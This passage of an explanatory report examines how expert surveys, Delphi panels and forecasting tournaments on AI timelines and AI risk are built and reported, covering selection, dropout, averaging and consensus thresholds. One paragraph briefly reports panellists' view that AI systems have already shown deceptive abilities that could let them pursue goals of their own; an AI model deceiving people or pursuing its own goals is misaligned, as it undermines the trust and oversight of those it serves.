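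| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculation for occupations gives 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The curves made little difference, but the choice between mean and median made a large one. Suppose five respondents put the probability of an event by 2040 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 90% and 95%. The mean is about 40% and the median is 10%. When opinion is split like this, the mean falls between the two groups, while the median falls within the larger one.

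Adamczewski had very low confidence that the median was an improvement, but more confidence that reports should show how much the respondents disagreed. In his analysis, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. He also found that the result for tasks had been reported far more widely than the one for occupations, so the public mostly heard the earlier date.

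Once the answers are in, then, an analyst can report 2047, 2073 or 2110 without misquoting anybody.

### Who receives an invitation

Selection starts when the organisers decide whom to invite. The Expert Survey invites people who have published at one of six venues, a rule that anybody can check. The rule admits people who have little experience or who have never thought about the future of their field. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years. The rule also leaves out engineers who build AI systems but don't publish, and people who study the technology's effects without doing technical research.

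Other organisers survey a community that already cares about the question. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, whose survey is among the earlier ones that Grace and colleagues list, questioned people attending a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. People who travel to such a meeting have probably already decided that the goal is achievable. Even if every attendee answers, the result still reflects the views of believers, and the non-response formula gives a bias of zero because it compares respondents only with the people invited.

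The wording of a question can change the forecast date more than the choice of community does. Grace and colleagues compare their results with forecasts of human-level or economically transformative AI by people who follow the subject closely. The forecasting group Samotsvety had a median of 2043. Two researchers known for their work on AI risk had also published medians, 2040 for Ajeya Cotra and 2060 for Holden Karnofsky. The conference authors' date for all tasks, 2047, falls within that range, but their date for all occupations is more than half a century later than any of those forecasts.

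Who is surveyed matters more for estimates of AI risk than for estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 4.75% among specialists in existential risk and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

### Asking the same panel again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) sends new questions each month to leading AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports on the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included questions about a scenario of rapid AI progress and about AI's effect on the United States over 20 years.

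A panel whose organisers choose the mix of experts does not represent AI researchers in general, and its combined answers depend on that mix. If the organisers doubled the number of economists, the median could move without anyone changing their mind. Reporting each group's results separately avoids this problem.

Asking the same people again shows change better than surveying new people each time. If the panel leans toward early dates by the same amount in every wave, the lean cancels out when a reader compares waves. Christiano similarly argued that self-selection in the Expert Survey distorts trends less than levels. The survey's date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after moving only one year in the previous six. The organisers had added four venues, but authors from the original two gave much the same answers as the full sample, so the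 wider invitation does not explain the shift.

A monthly panel, however, is again subject to attrition. If 95% of the remaining members answer each new wave and nobody returns after leaving, 70% of the first wave's members answer the eighth. If 90% answer each wave, the figure is 48%. If sceptics of fast progress left sooner than enthusiasts, the panel's dates would move earlier even if nobody changed their mind, so a report that experts have "updated" needs to compare the same people's answers in both waves, as Gordon and Helmer did for their panel on war.

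### What AI had done in mathematics by November 2026

Even a perfectly representative survey measures only what researchers believe, and they can be wrong. Two forecasts about mathematics in the 2023 survey, each based on about 250 people's estimates, can already be compared with events. Respondents gave a 50% chance that within 22 years, by about 2045, AI could routinely and autonomously find and prove theorems good enough for top journals. They gave a 50% chance that within 27 years, by about 2050, it could solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Both questions set a low bar, counting a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to build such a system and finish it within a year.

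On 20 November 2026, three years after the survey, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem dating from 1859, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

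The survey's wording required the system to solve the problem "without more input from humans", which is stricter than "solved with AI". Alpöge had guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A result from the previous month came closer to meeting the survey's condition. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture in theoretical computer science.

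The milestone for publishable theorems is harder to judge because it requires AI to choose the theorems and to succeed routinely. But in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major problems, when the survey's 50% date was still almost two decades away.

A forecast of a 50% chance by 2050 is consistent with a solution in 2026, and some respondents may have expected one that early. Still, anyone who planned around 2050 would have been unprepared.

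Self-selection can't account for a gap of this size. If we treat the 27 years as a simple average, and the average forecast of everyone invited had been three years, then 0.15 × 27 + 0.85 × *N* = 3, where *N* is the average forecast of the researchers who did not answer. *N* would be about −1.2, so those researchers would have had to believe, on average, that AI had already solved such a problem more than a year before the survey. If all 18,459 had answered as the respondents did, the forecast would have had no non-response bias, and its 50% date would still have fallen about 24 years after the proof.

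## How firm is the expert agreement on AI risk?

The surveys of AI researchers focus mainly on when advanced AI will arrive. From September to November 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran the largest Delphi study of how dangerous it will be. They put 24 risks to 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds. Saeri and colleagues published the results in June 2026. Their headline finding was that the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

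For each risk, panellists spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Panellists scored each risk for two futures, one in which organisations and governments take no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and one in which they make cost-effective efforts ("pragmatic mitigations"). They also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor (such as AI developers, users and regulators) and 14 sectors of the economy are to each risk, and how responsible each kind of actor is for dealing with it.

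The researchers applied a consensus threshold only to the 1-to-5 ratings. Each probability is an average over everyone who rated that risk, so the figure of 18 risks does not imply that panellists agreed with one another.

### Who got onto the panel

The organisers emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They also approached people through their own networks and put up a public form where people could nominate themselves. They could track invitations only for the database and the colleagues' nominations, where 163 of 826 people (20%) completed the survey. As many as 109 of the 272 panellists (40%) therefore came through the networks or the public form, and nobody can calculate a response rate for them.

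The organisers required volunteers to have at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, and 269 of the 272 met the first condition. This excluded people without a relevant background, but it also filled the panel with people who work on the harms of AI, and someone who thinks those harms are trivial is unlikely to have spent two years on them. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, by contrast, invites anyone who has published at certain venues, whatever they work on. On the volunteer panel, only nine of the 227 members who gave their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company.

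Saeri and colleagues warn that people who nominate themselves for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general, and that panellists rated only risks in their own areas, where they may be especially concerned. Nobody knows how large either effect is, but a simple calculation illustrates what self-selection could do. With a 20% response rate, the error in an average is 80% of the gap between those who answered and those who did not. If the experts who ignored the invitation would have put each risk five percentage points lower, the averages are four points too high. The estimate for false or misleading information would then fall from 12.8% to below 10%, while the estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, would stay well above it. For that second average to be 10% among everyone invited, those who didn't answer would have had to give about 7%, a third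 of the panel's figure.

The untracked channels could also have affected the results. Suppose 40% of the people who rated a risk were volunteers who gave it a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the invited experts gave it 8%. The overall average would be 12.8%, the same as the published figure for false information, and a reader could not tell that the invited experts were below 10%. Separate averages for each channel would show whether anything like this happened.

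### Twenty-four overlapping panels

Each panellist rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, between eight and nine on average. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the lack of transparency in AI systems. A ranking of the 24 risks therefore compares the opinions of 24 different, overlapping groups. If specialists in weapons are generally more pessimistic than specialists in toxic content, that difference alone will push weapons up the ranking.

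One question avoided this problem by asking panellists to pick the three risks, out of all 24, that worried them most over the next five years. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in 26.8% of the answers. Power centralisation followed with 23.5%, then disinformation with 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality with 21.6% each. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared in 12.5% of answers (three in 24). So the panel leaned toward certain risks, but almost three-quarters of those who answered did not choose even the most popular one. Saeri and colleagues describe this as dispersion rather than consensus.

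The two lists also differ. Competitive pressure among AI developers and false information are among the five most severe risks, as rated by specialists in each, but neither is among the five most common worries. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the worries and twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own field may be more vivid to them, or that panellists care about things the severity scale doesn't capture. Specialists could also know more about the risks in their field. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. A policymaker's priorities would therefore depend on which list they used.

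### The 58 who left

Of the 272 panellists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. That is good retention for such a long questionnaire, in which a panellist with eight or nine areas of expertise had to supply roughly 320 numbers to answer everything. Many panellists are also among the paper's 188 authors, only five of whom formed the core research team. Authorship may have helped to keep panellists in the study, although Saeri and colleagues don't describe it as a reward for finishing.

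Saeri and colleagues don't explain in the paper's text what happened to the answers of the 58 who left, and the numbers they report support different conclusions. They report 34 to 163 raters per risk. Among all 272 experts, exactly 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm and 163 in transparency, which suggests that the last answers of people who left were still counted. The percentages for the question about the three biggest worries suggest otherwise. According to the supplement, all 272 experts saw that question, but the reported 21.6% can't be a share of 272, since 58 people would be 21.3% and 59 would be 21.7%. All five of the leading percentages fit a total of 213, almost exactly the number who finished.

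If the severity figures include the leavers' answers, dropout can't have removed dissent from them, but they then combine answers from people who had seen all the feedback with answers from people who had seen little or none. If the figures exclude those answers, dropout could have removed dissent. The effect on the probabilities would probably be small. If the 58 leavers had given estimates five points lower than everyone else's, losing them would have raised an average by about one point.

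The ratings from 1 to 5 are more exposed to dropout, because consensus requires at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median. Suppose 100 people rate an item and 86 are within one point, so it fails. If 21 people leave, including eight of the 14 outliers, 73 of the remaining 79 are within one point of the median. That is 92%, so the item can now pass although nobody changed their mind.

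Saeri and colleagues report no comparison between the first-round ratings of experts who dropped out and those who stayed. They have put their data online, so other researchers could make one if the files link each person's answers across rounds.

### Answers filled in from the round before

Saeri and colleagues pre-filled the later questionnaires with each panellist's earlier answers to reduce the work of giving 320 numbers per person. But a panellist who clicked through the last round without rereading anything would have recorded unchanged answers, so an unchanged answer could reflect a considered view or a lack of time.

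Pre-filling works against forced consensus because panellists need more effort to change a rating than to keep it. Sackman's tired panellists, by contrast, gave way to the majority to get the study finished. Pre-filling works equally against learning, since it also takes more effort to change a rating in response to a good argument. The feedback was of the more useful kind, with histograms of the group's ratings, the anonymous comments in full, and AI-generated summaries of them. According to the summary, panellists had a real disagreement about the risk that AI systems pursue goals of their own. Some thought that AI had already demonstrated the deceptive abilities this would take. Others replied that AI has no true goals and that any harm comes from human values built into the model.

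Three rounds did not resolve that disagreement. Saeri and colleagues list AI misalignment among the risks on which panellists disagreed more, along with dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and the welfare of AI systems, and they point to the lack of historical precedents. They report final results without the first-round averages, so readers can't tell how much the estimates moved or in which direction.

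### Why extreme ratings pass more easily

The panel judged AI users and members of the public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies to be the most responsible for addressing them. Most of the consensus the study measured concerns judgements like these. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the pairs of actor and risk with a median vulnerability of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but on 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most on who is highly vulnerable and diverge on judgements in the middle of the scale.

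The scale can produce this pattern even if experts agree equally well about everything. Suppose that each panellist has an underlying opinion that need not be a whole number, that these opinions follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of one point, and that each panellist ticks the nearest number from 1 to 5. An opinion between 2.5 and 3.5 becomes a 3. An opinion of 4.6 becomes a 5, and so does an opinion of 6, because the scale has no higher number. If the average opinion is μ, the shares are

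share answering 3 = Φ(3.5 − μ) − Φ(2.5 − μ)

share answering 5 = 1 − Φ(4.5 − μ)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The share answering 3 is largest when μ is exactly 3, and even then it is only 38%. The share answering 5 has no such ceiling and keeps growing as μ rises.

How much this matters depends on the definition of consensus, and Saeri and colleagues give three. In their methods section, at least 90% of answers must lie within one point of the median and more than 60% must be on the median itself. In the supplement's explanation of the design, the second figure is 50%. The chart notes mention only the 90% condition. The table applies the loosest and strictest definitions to panels that all have the same one-point spread of opinion.

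| Average opinion | Median answer | On the median | Within one point of it | Passes 90% condition alone | Also passes with over 60% on the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3 | 38% | 87% | No | No |
| 4.0 | 4 | 38% | 93% | Yes | No |
| 4.6 | 5 | 54% | 86% | No | No |
| 4.8 | 5 | 62% | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| 5.0 | 5 | 69% | 93% | Yes | Yes |

A panel with an average opinion of 4.8 reaches consensus under every version of the rule, while a panel with an average of 3.0 fails every version, even though opinions vary equally within each. The first panel's ratings understate its disagreement because people who would have gone above 5 have to answer 5. Opinions near the middle can spread in both directions, so the scale records all of the second panel's disagreement.

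This doesn't prove that the pattern in the study is an artefact. Experts may really find it easier to agree that the public is exposed to disinformation than to agree on how exposed a software company is. But the contrast between 81% and 14% is not evidence that they do, because it would appear either way. Saeri and colleagues call their threshold conservative, and it is for items in the middle of the scale. More than 60% of a panel will answer 3 only if the standard deviation of its opinions is below about 0.6 points. If the researchers applied the strict version, the panel therefore agreed more closely on the few items with a median of 3 that passed than it would need to for an item rated 5 to pass.

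The same reasoning makes one less prominent result more persuasive. The panel reached consensus on a median vulnerability of 2 for most risks to companies that provide computing power, cloud services and data. Panelists could have rated vulnerability higher or lower than 2, so the end of the scale explains less of their agreement, at least under the strict version of the rule. Under the loose version, a median of 2 passes as easily as a median of 4 does in the table.

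### What the 10% figure averages

Saeri and colleagues applied no consensus threshold to the probabilities of harm. They argue that a standard cutoff is unsuitable for whole distributions, which they asked for because a single category would have hidden each expert's uncertainty. Applying no threshold avoids most of the problems of fixed cutoffs. They also report how far each average might vary by chance, using a bootstrap, which recalculates the average many times on random resamples of the raters. These are the figures for the five risks with the highest expected severity under business as usual.

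| Risk | Panellists claiming expertise | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The interval for false information includes 10%, so a different sample of specialists might have put even this risk, one of the five most severe, on the other side of that threshold. The intervals account only for this sampling variation. If all the raters lean the same way because worried people were more likely to take part, every resample leans that way too.

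The researchers reintroduce a cutoff when they count the risks above 10%. They describe 10% as a reference level for comparing the 24 distributions, not an objective threshold, and caution that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it. The count is weaker still for the scenario with pragmatic mitigations, where five risks stayed above 10%, with averages of 11% or 12%. One of the five, environmental harm, had 34 raters, and the intervals in the table extend several points on either side even with at least twice as many raters.

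An average can also pass 10% when most of the panel is far below it. If 61 of the 71 specialists in false information had given 5% and the other ten had given 60%, the average would be 12.7%. The real distribution is surely less extreme, but Saeri and colleagues report that panellists diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophe. A median for each risk would have shown whether the typical specialist was above or below 10%.

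The publicity mostly left out these qualifications. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) presents the averages as what "experts believe". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary, states that 18 risk domains "carry" a probability of at least 10%, as if the panel had measured a property of the risks. The summary gives the number of experts but not the response rate, the dropout or the number of raters per risk.

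MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the probabilities into one figure, because the categories overlap. For example, if 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all 18 described the same event, it would be 10%. The panel never estimated how the risks are connected, so its answers are compatible with almost any figure in between and don't support a total.

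### What counted as a catastrophe

The severity scale covered ten areas of harm, from deaths to privacy, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that its levels may not match across them. For instance, a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Because different kinds of harm could count as catastrophic, two panellists who both gave 15% may have had different disasters in mind.

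Financial loss was probably the easiest way to reach the catastrophic level. In a pilot with six experts, that level began at $10 billion, and the team raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. But "severe" ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion had no level. It was also unclear whether losses add up over the five years. One panellist wrote that modest measures would struggle to keep the cost of discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year. That comes to $100 billion over five years, which is catastrophic only if the yearly losses are added together.

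Another panellist asked whether to measure harm absolutely or against what would have happened without AI. Their example was a formula for estimating kidney function that works worse for some groups of patients, who then wait longer for transplants. The formula causes deaths when compared with a perfect test, but may not when compared with an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance might not cover. Experts who answer this question differently will give different numbers even if they agree on all the facts.

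The 48 panellists who rated the welfare of AI systems had to fit it into a scale of harms to people. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts because the panellists' comments showed that they had interpreted the questions in different ways. The researchers caution against reading the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

They also compared their averages with outside forecasts and found them broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, since it would count 2% and 20% as consistent. Forecasting tournaments are harder to compare. Their forecasts of an AI catastrophe for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but they defined a catastrophe as around 800 million deaths, not one million.

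### Where long argument changed little

The MIT and Queensland panelists were people who study AI risk, and they exchanged written comments. Two other exercises deliberately recruited people who disagreed and gave them months or a shared task in which to persuade one another.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants included experts on the threats in question and superforecasters. Karger and colleagues (2023) explain in *Forecasting existential risks* that the design rewarded thoughtful forecasts, explanations, persuasion and updating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce forecasts both groups could agree on.

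Experts and superforecasters disagreed about catastrophic risks in the forecasting tournament described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). The median expert ended with a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, from all causes, while the median superforecaster ended with 9% and 1%. The relative gap was wider for extinction caused by AI, where the specialists' median was more than 12 times the superforecasters'. Karger and colleagues report minimal convergence over the whole tournament.

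This is close to the opposite of what Delphi panels usually produce, and dropout can't explain it, because losing dissenters would have narrowed the gap. Incentives may have played a part. Tournament participants competed for prizes, so giving up a forecast they believed in could cost them money on the questions that would soon have answers, whereas a Delphi panellist loses nothing by drifting toward the median. Participants also saw two groups with different claims to authority, which may have made the overall majority less persuasive.

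In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) studied 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The study used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would shift their beliefs about 2100 the most. Neither group moved far toward the other.

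The gap between the two groups is easier to judge in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 830. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need to see evidence around 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Few events before 2030 could plausibly be that informative. If the two groups were the same size and a report gave only the average of their medians, the figure would be 10%, which neither group held. The reference level for the MIT and Queensland panel was also 10%, and the panel's published averages don't show whether its members were similarly split.

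If the aim is to learn what people think, a method can succeed even when participants don't converge. The arguments in the two tournaments gave nobody a reason to report a consensus that didn't exist, but they left readers with two very different numbers and no obvious way to choose between them.

### How their near-term AI forecasts fared

One way to choose between the groups is to see which has been more accurate so far. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), the organisers scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by mid-2025. Four concerned AI. Three of these asked about scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal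 standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But faster progress in language models lies behind all four, so the combined evidence is closer in strength to the two-to-four-fold ratio from a single question.

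A common objection to the MIT and Queensland panel, which Saeri and colleagues raise themselves, is that its members are specialists with no record of accurate forecasting. In the tournament, people with such a record did worse on AI than the specialists did. But forecasting test scores is a different task from forecasting harm, and the experts' advantage did not extend to other subjects. Experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. They seem to have expected more change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

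*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) also reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but neither group's individual forecasts beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

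The organisers divided participants into four groups by their short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so giving more weight to the most accurate participants would have left the estimate of AI risk roughly unchanged.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, when the MIT and Queensland forecasts also end. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The domain experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

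## Can a panel settle how AI systems and their developers should behave?

The claim that developers should let outsiders test their most capable models is a norm, a claim about what people ought to do. No event can prove it right or wrong, whereas by 2030 anyone will be able to check whether the forecasts of AI catastrophe came true. An accident with an untested model might change many minds, but someone who thinks outside testing exposes trade secrets could accept every fact about the accident and still oppose the norm.

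Most norms also rest on factual assumptions, which evidence can correct. The rule that a chatbot should refer a suicidal user to a crisis service assumes that such services help. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, text-based services staffed by people reduce distress in the short term, but there is too little evidence that they reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Better trials could settle whether they do, but not how hard a chatbot should press someone who has already refused help, because that depends on how to weigh the person's safety against their wish to be left alone.

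When a panel sets norms, the consensus threshold decides which rules are adopted, whereas in forecasting it only affects how organisers describe the panel. A high threshold for norms favours existing practice. Suppose 60% of a panel thinks developers should warn governments before releasing a powerful model, but the cutoff is 75%, so the rule fails. The opposite rule, that developers need not give a warning, would also fail, with at most 40% support. But developers who give no warning today can carry on as if the panel had sided with them.

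Dropout also does a different kind of damage when a panel rates rules instead of making forecasts. Suppose a panel is rating a rule that chatbots must remind users in every conversation that the chatbot is not a professional, and three opponents of the rule leave. They may have been the members who worried most about distressed people abandoning a chat that keeps repeating a disclaimer. The panel would then have lost a value, and no later event would reveal the loss. If three members left a forecasting panel, the outcome would eventually show whether their estimates were wrong.

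Panels on AI produce many norms, including the ratings by Saeri and colleagues' panel of who is responsible for dealing with each risk.

### Fifty practices for AI companies

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports an April and May 2023 survey that asked experts what "AGI labs" should do. The paper uses this term for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Respondents rated 50 statements from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2). The survey was run once and had no consensus threshold.

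On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each practice, and 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings were disagreements. Seven practices reached 98% agreement, including third-party audits of models, tests for dangerous capabilities, and red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people and 51 answered, 25 of whom worked at AGI labs. They chose sectors first, then organisations, then individuals with relevant publications or roles, and they acknowledge that the list probably favoured people they knew. The choice of whom to invite matters more than non-response. Even if all 41 people who did not answer had opposed third-party audits, 50 of the 92 (54%) would have supported them, and if half had opposed them, support would have been about 77%. Schuett and colleagues suggest that later surveys include safety engineers and people from industries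 such as aviation and nuclear power.

They also suspect that abstract wording raised agreement, but they call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because others can work out the details of widely supported practices later. The conflicts are over those details. Two people can both favour audits and disagree about who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see, and whether a bad result should stop a release. The median respondent took 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all 50, which left little time to think about such questions.

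Four of the five practices with the highest average ratings were things companies were already doing or had announced. By the team's own account, the leading labs already assessed risks before release, used red teams and were working on tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had announced plans for third-party audits. The five practices with the lowest average ratings included warning other labs before releasing a powerful model, warning governments, and letting labs scrutinise one another, all of which would give outsiders more influence over a company.

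Warning other labs was the only practice without majority support. The published percentages imply that, of the 38 people who answered, 16 agreed, 5 disagreed, 11 were neutral and 6 did not know. Support was 42% among everyone who answered, 50% if those who did not know are excluded, and 76% if neutral answers are excluded as well. With a 75% cutoff, warning other labs would become a recommended practice only if both groups were excluded.

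The make-up of the panel may also affect its results. Lab employees gave an average of 0.5 to warning a government body before release, while academics gave it 1.5. On pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities, lab employees averaged 1.4 and everyone else 1.9. The groups were too small for either difference to be statistically significant. If the differences are real, inviting fewer lab employees would have produced a stricter list.

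### A panel that looked for disagreement

A year later, a European panel with almost no company employees took a harder line on voluntary measures. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a policy Delphi, the variant that maps disagreement, on the future of AI regulation in the European Union. They invited 203 officials, academics, think-tank staff and industry experts, of whom 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 answered both. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

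In an ordinary Delphi study, losing 10 of 22 panellists would cast doubt on any rise in agreement. It did less harm here because the second questionnaire asked new questions and the team reported each item's results from the round in which it was asked. Departures therefore could not raise agreement on earlier items. The organisers also let in seven newcomers to widen the range of views. The disadvantage of asking new questions is that panellists never reconsidered their ratings after seeing the group's, so the exercise was closer to two linked surveys than to a Delphi study.

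The survey's most useful feature was that panellists rated eight future developments for both likelihood and desirability. For example, 86% thought strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade were desirable, but only about a quarter thought them likely. And 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up, which 86% considered undesirable. By 2030, events will have tested the forecast about global institutions, but not whether those institutions are desirable. Asking panellists only whether they "agree" with such a statement would mix the two judgements.

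Panellists still disagreed in ways the scores did not show. They gave similar numerical estimates of AI's risks, but in their comments some worried about harms to society in the coming years and others about threats to human survival. Several wrote in favour of citizen participation, yet it came last when the panel had to rank priorities. The consensus labels could also mislead, because the team added together the shares for the two most popular neighbouring answers. For example, when 41% called severe restrictions on large AI models unlikely and another 41% were neutral, the result counted as "high" consensus.

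In the second round, 80% rejected the idea that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of panellists may have increased the panel's confidence in formal regulation. They also contrast some of their results with an earlier Delphi study by Bernd Stahl and others, in which regulation was among the least supported ways to govern AI. The European result doesn't contradict the 2023 survey, since someone can want companies to commission audits but not trust them to do so without a law. But a reader's idea of what experts recommend would depend heavily on which of these three studies they saw.

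### Clinicians who judge chatbots' answers

Companies also use expert judgements to train and test their models, so a rating can shape what a chatbot tells millions of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians from the company's network of almost 300. OpenAI used the network to build tests of its models, as it had for HealthBench, its benchmark for answers to health questions. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses to users with signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. They agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases.

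Some of that agreement would occur by chance. A common correction is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If observed agreement is 74%, κ depends on how often clinicians call a response undesirable. If each does so half the time, two clinicians will agree by chance on 50% of responses, and κ is 0.48. If each does so only one time in five, chance agreement is 68%, and κ falls to 0.19. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair.

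The average also doesn't show where the disagreement lies. Clinicians would agree 74% of the time if about 15% of them dissented on every response, or if they were unanimous on 48% of the responses and evenly split on the rest. A majority vote is a reasonable summary in the first case, but in the second the profession has no shared view on about half of the material. OpenAI does not report which case is closer to the truth, or how it settled disputed cases before using the ratings.

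In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute session to align their standards, then rated 360 chatbot responses on eight qualities from 1 to 5. Only about 27% of the variation in the ratings came from differences between the responses. The rest came from the raters and from error. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that could reinforce hallucinations or encourage suicidal thoughts, but the average distance from the mean was only 0.14 points greater there than for attention deficit disorder, the least disputed topic.

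The raters disagreed most over whether a response made the chatbot's limits clear. In 163 of the 170 cases where one psychiatrist gave a 4, another gave the same response a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter rater gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, while the more lenient one was satisfied if it did not claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. Averaging their scores gives a 3, which suggests a mediocre response, although one psychiatrist found it good and the other inadequate. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging erases professional philosophies that are each defensible.

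The evidence for this reading is strong on disclaimers and weaker elsewhere. Reliability can also be low when the responses being rated differ little. The paper is inconsistent about whether a high score on the harm scales means more harm or less, so those ratings are hard to interpret. Three psychiatrists are also too few to show how common each philosophy is. A larger panel would show whether half the profession holds the strict view or only one in fifty, though it would not resolve the disagreement.

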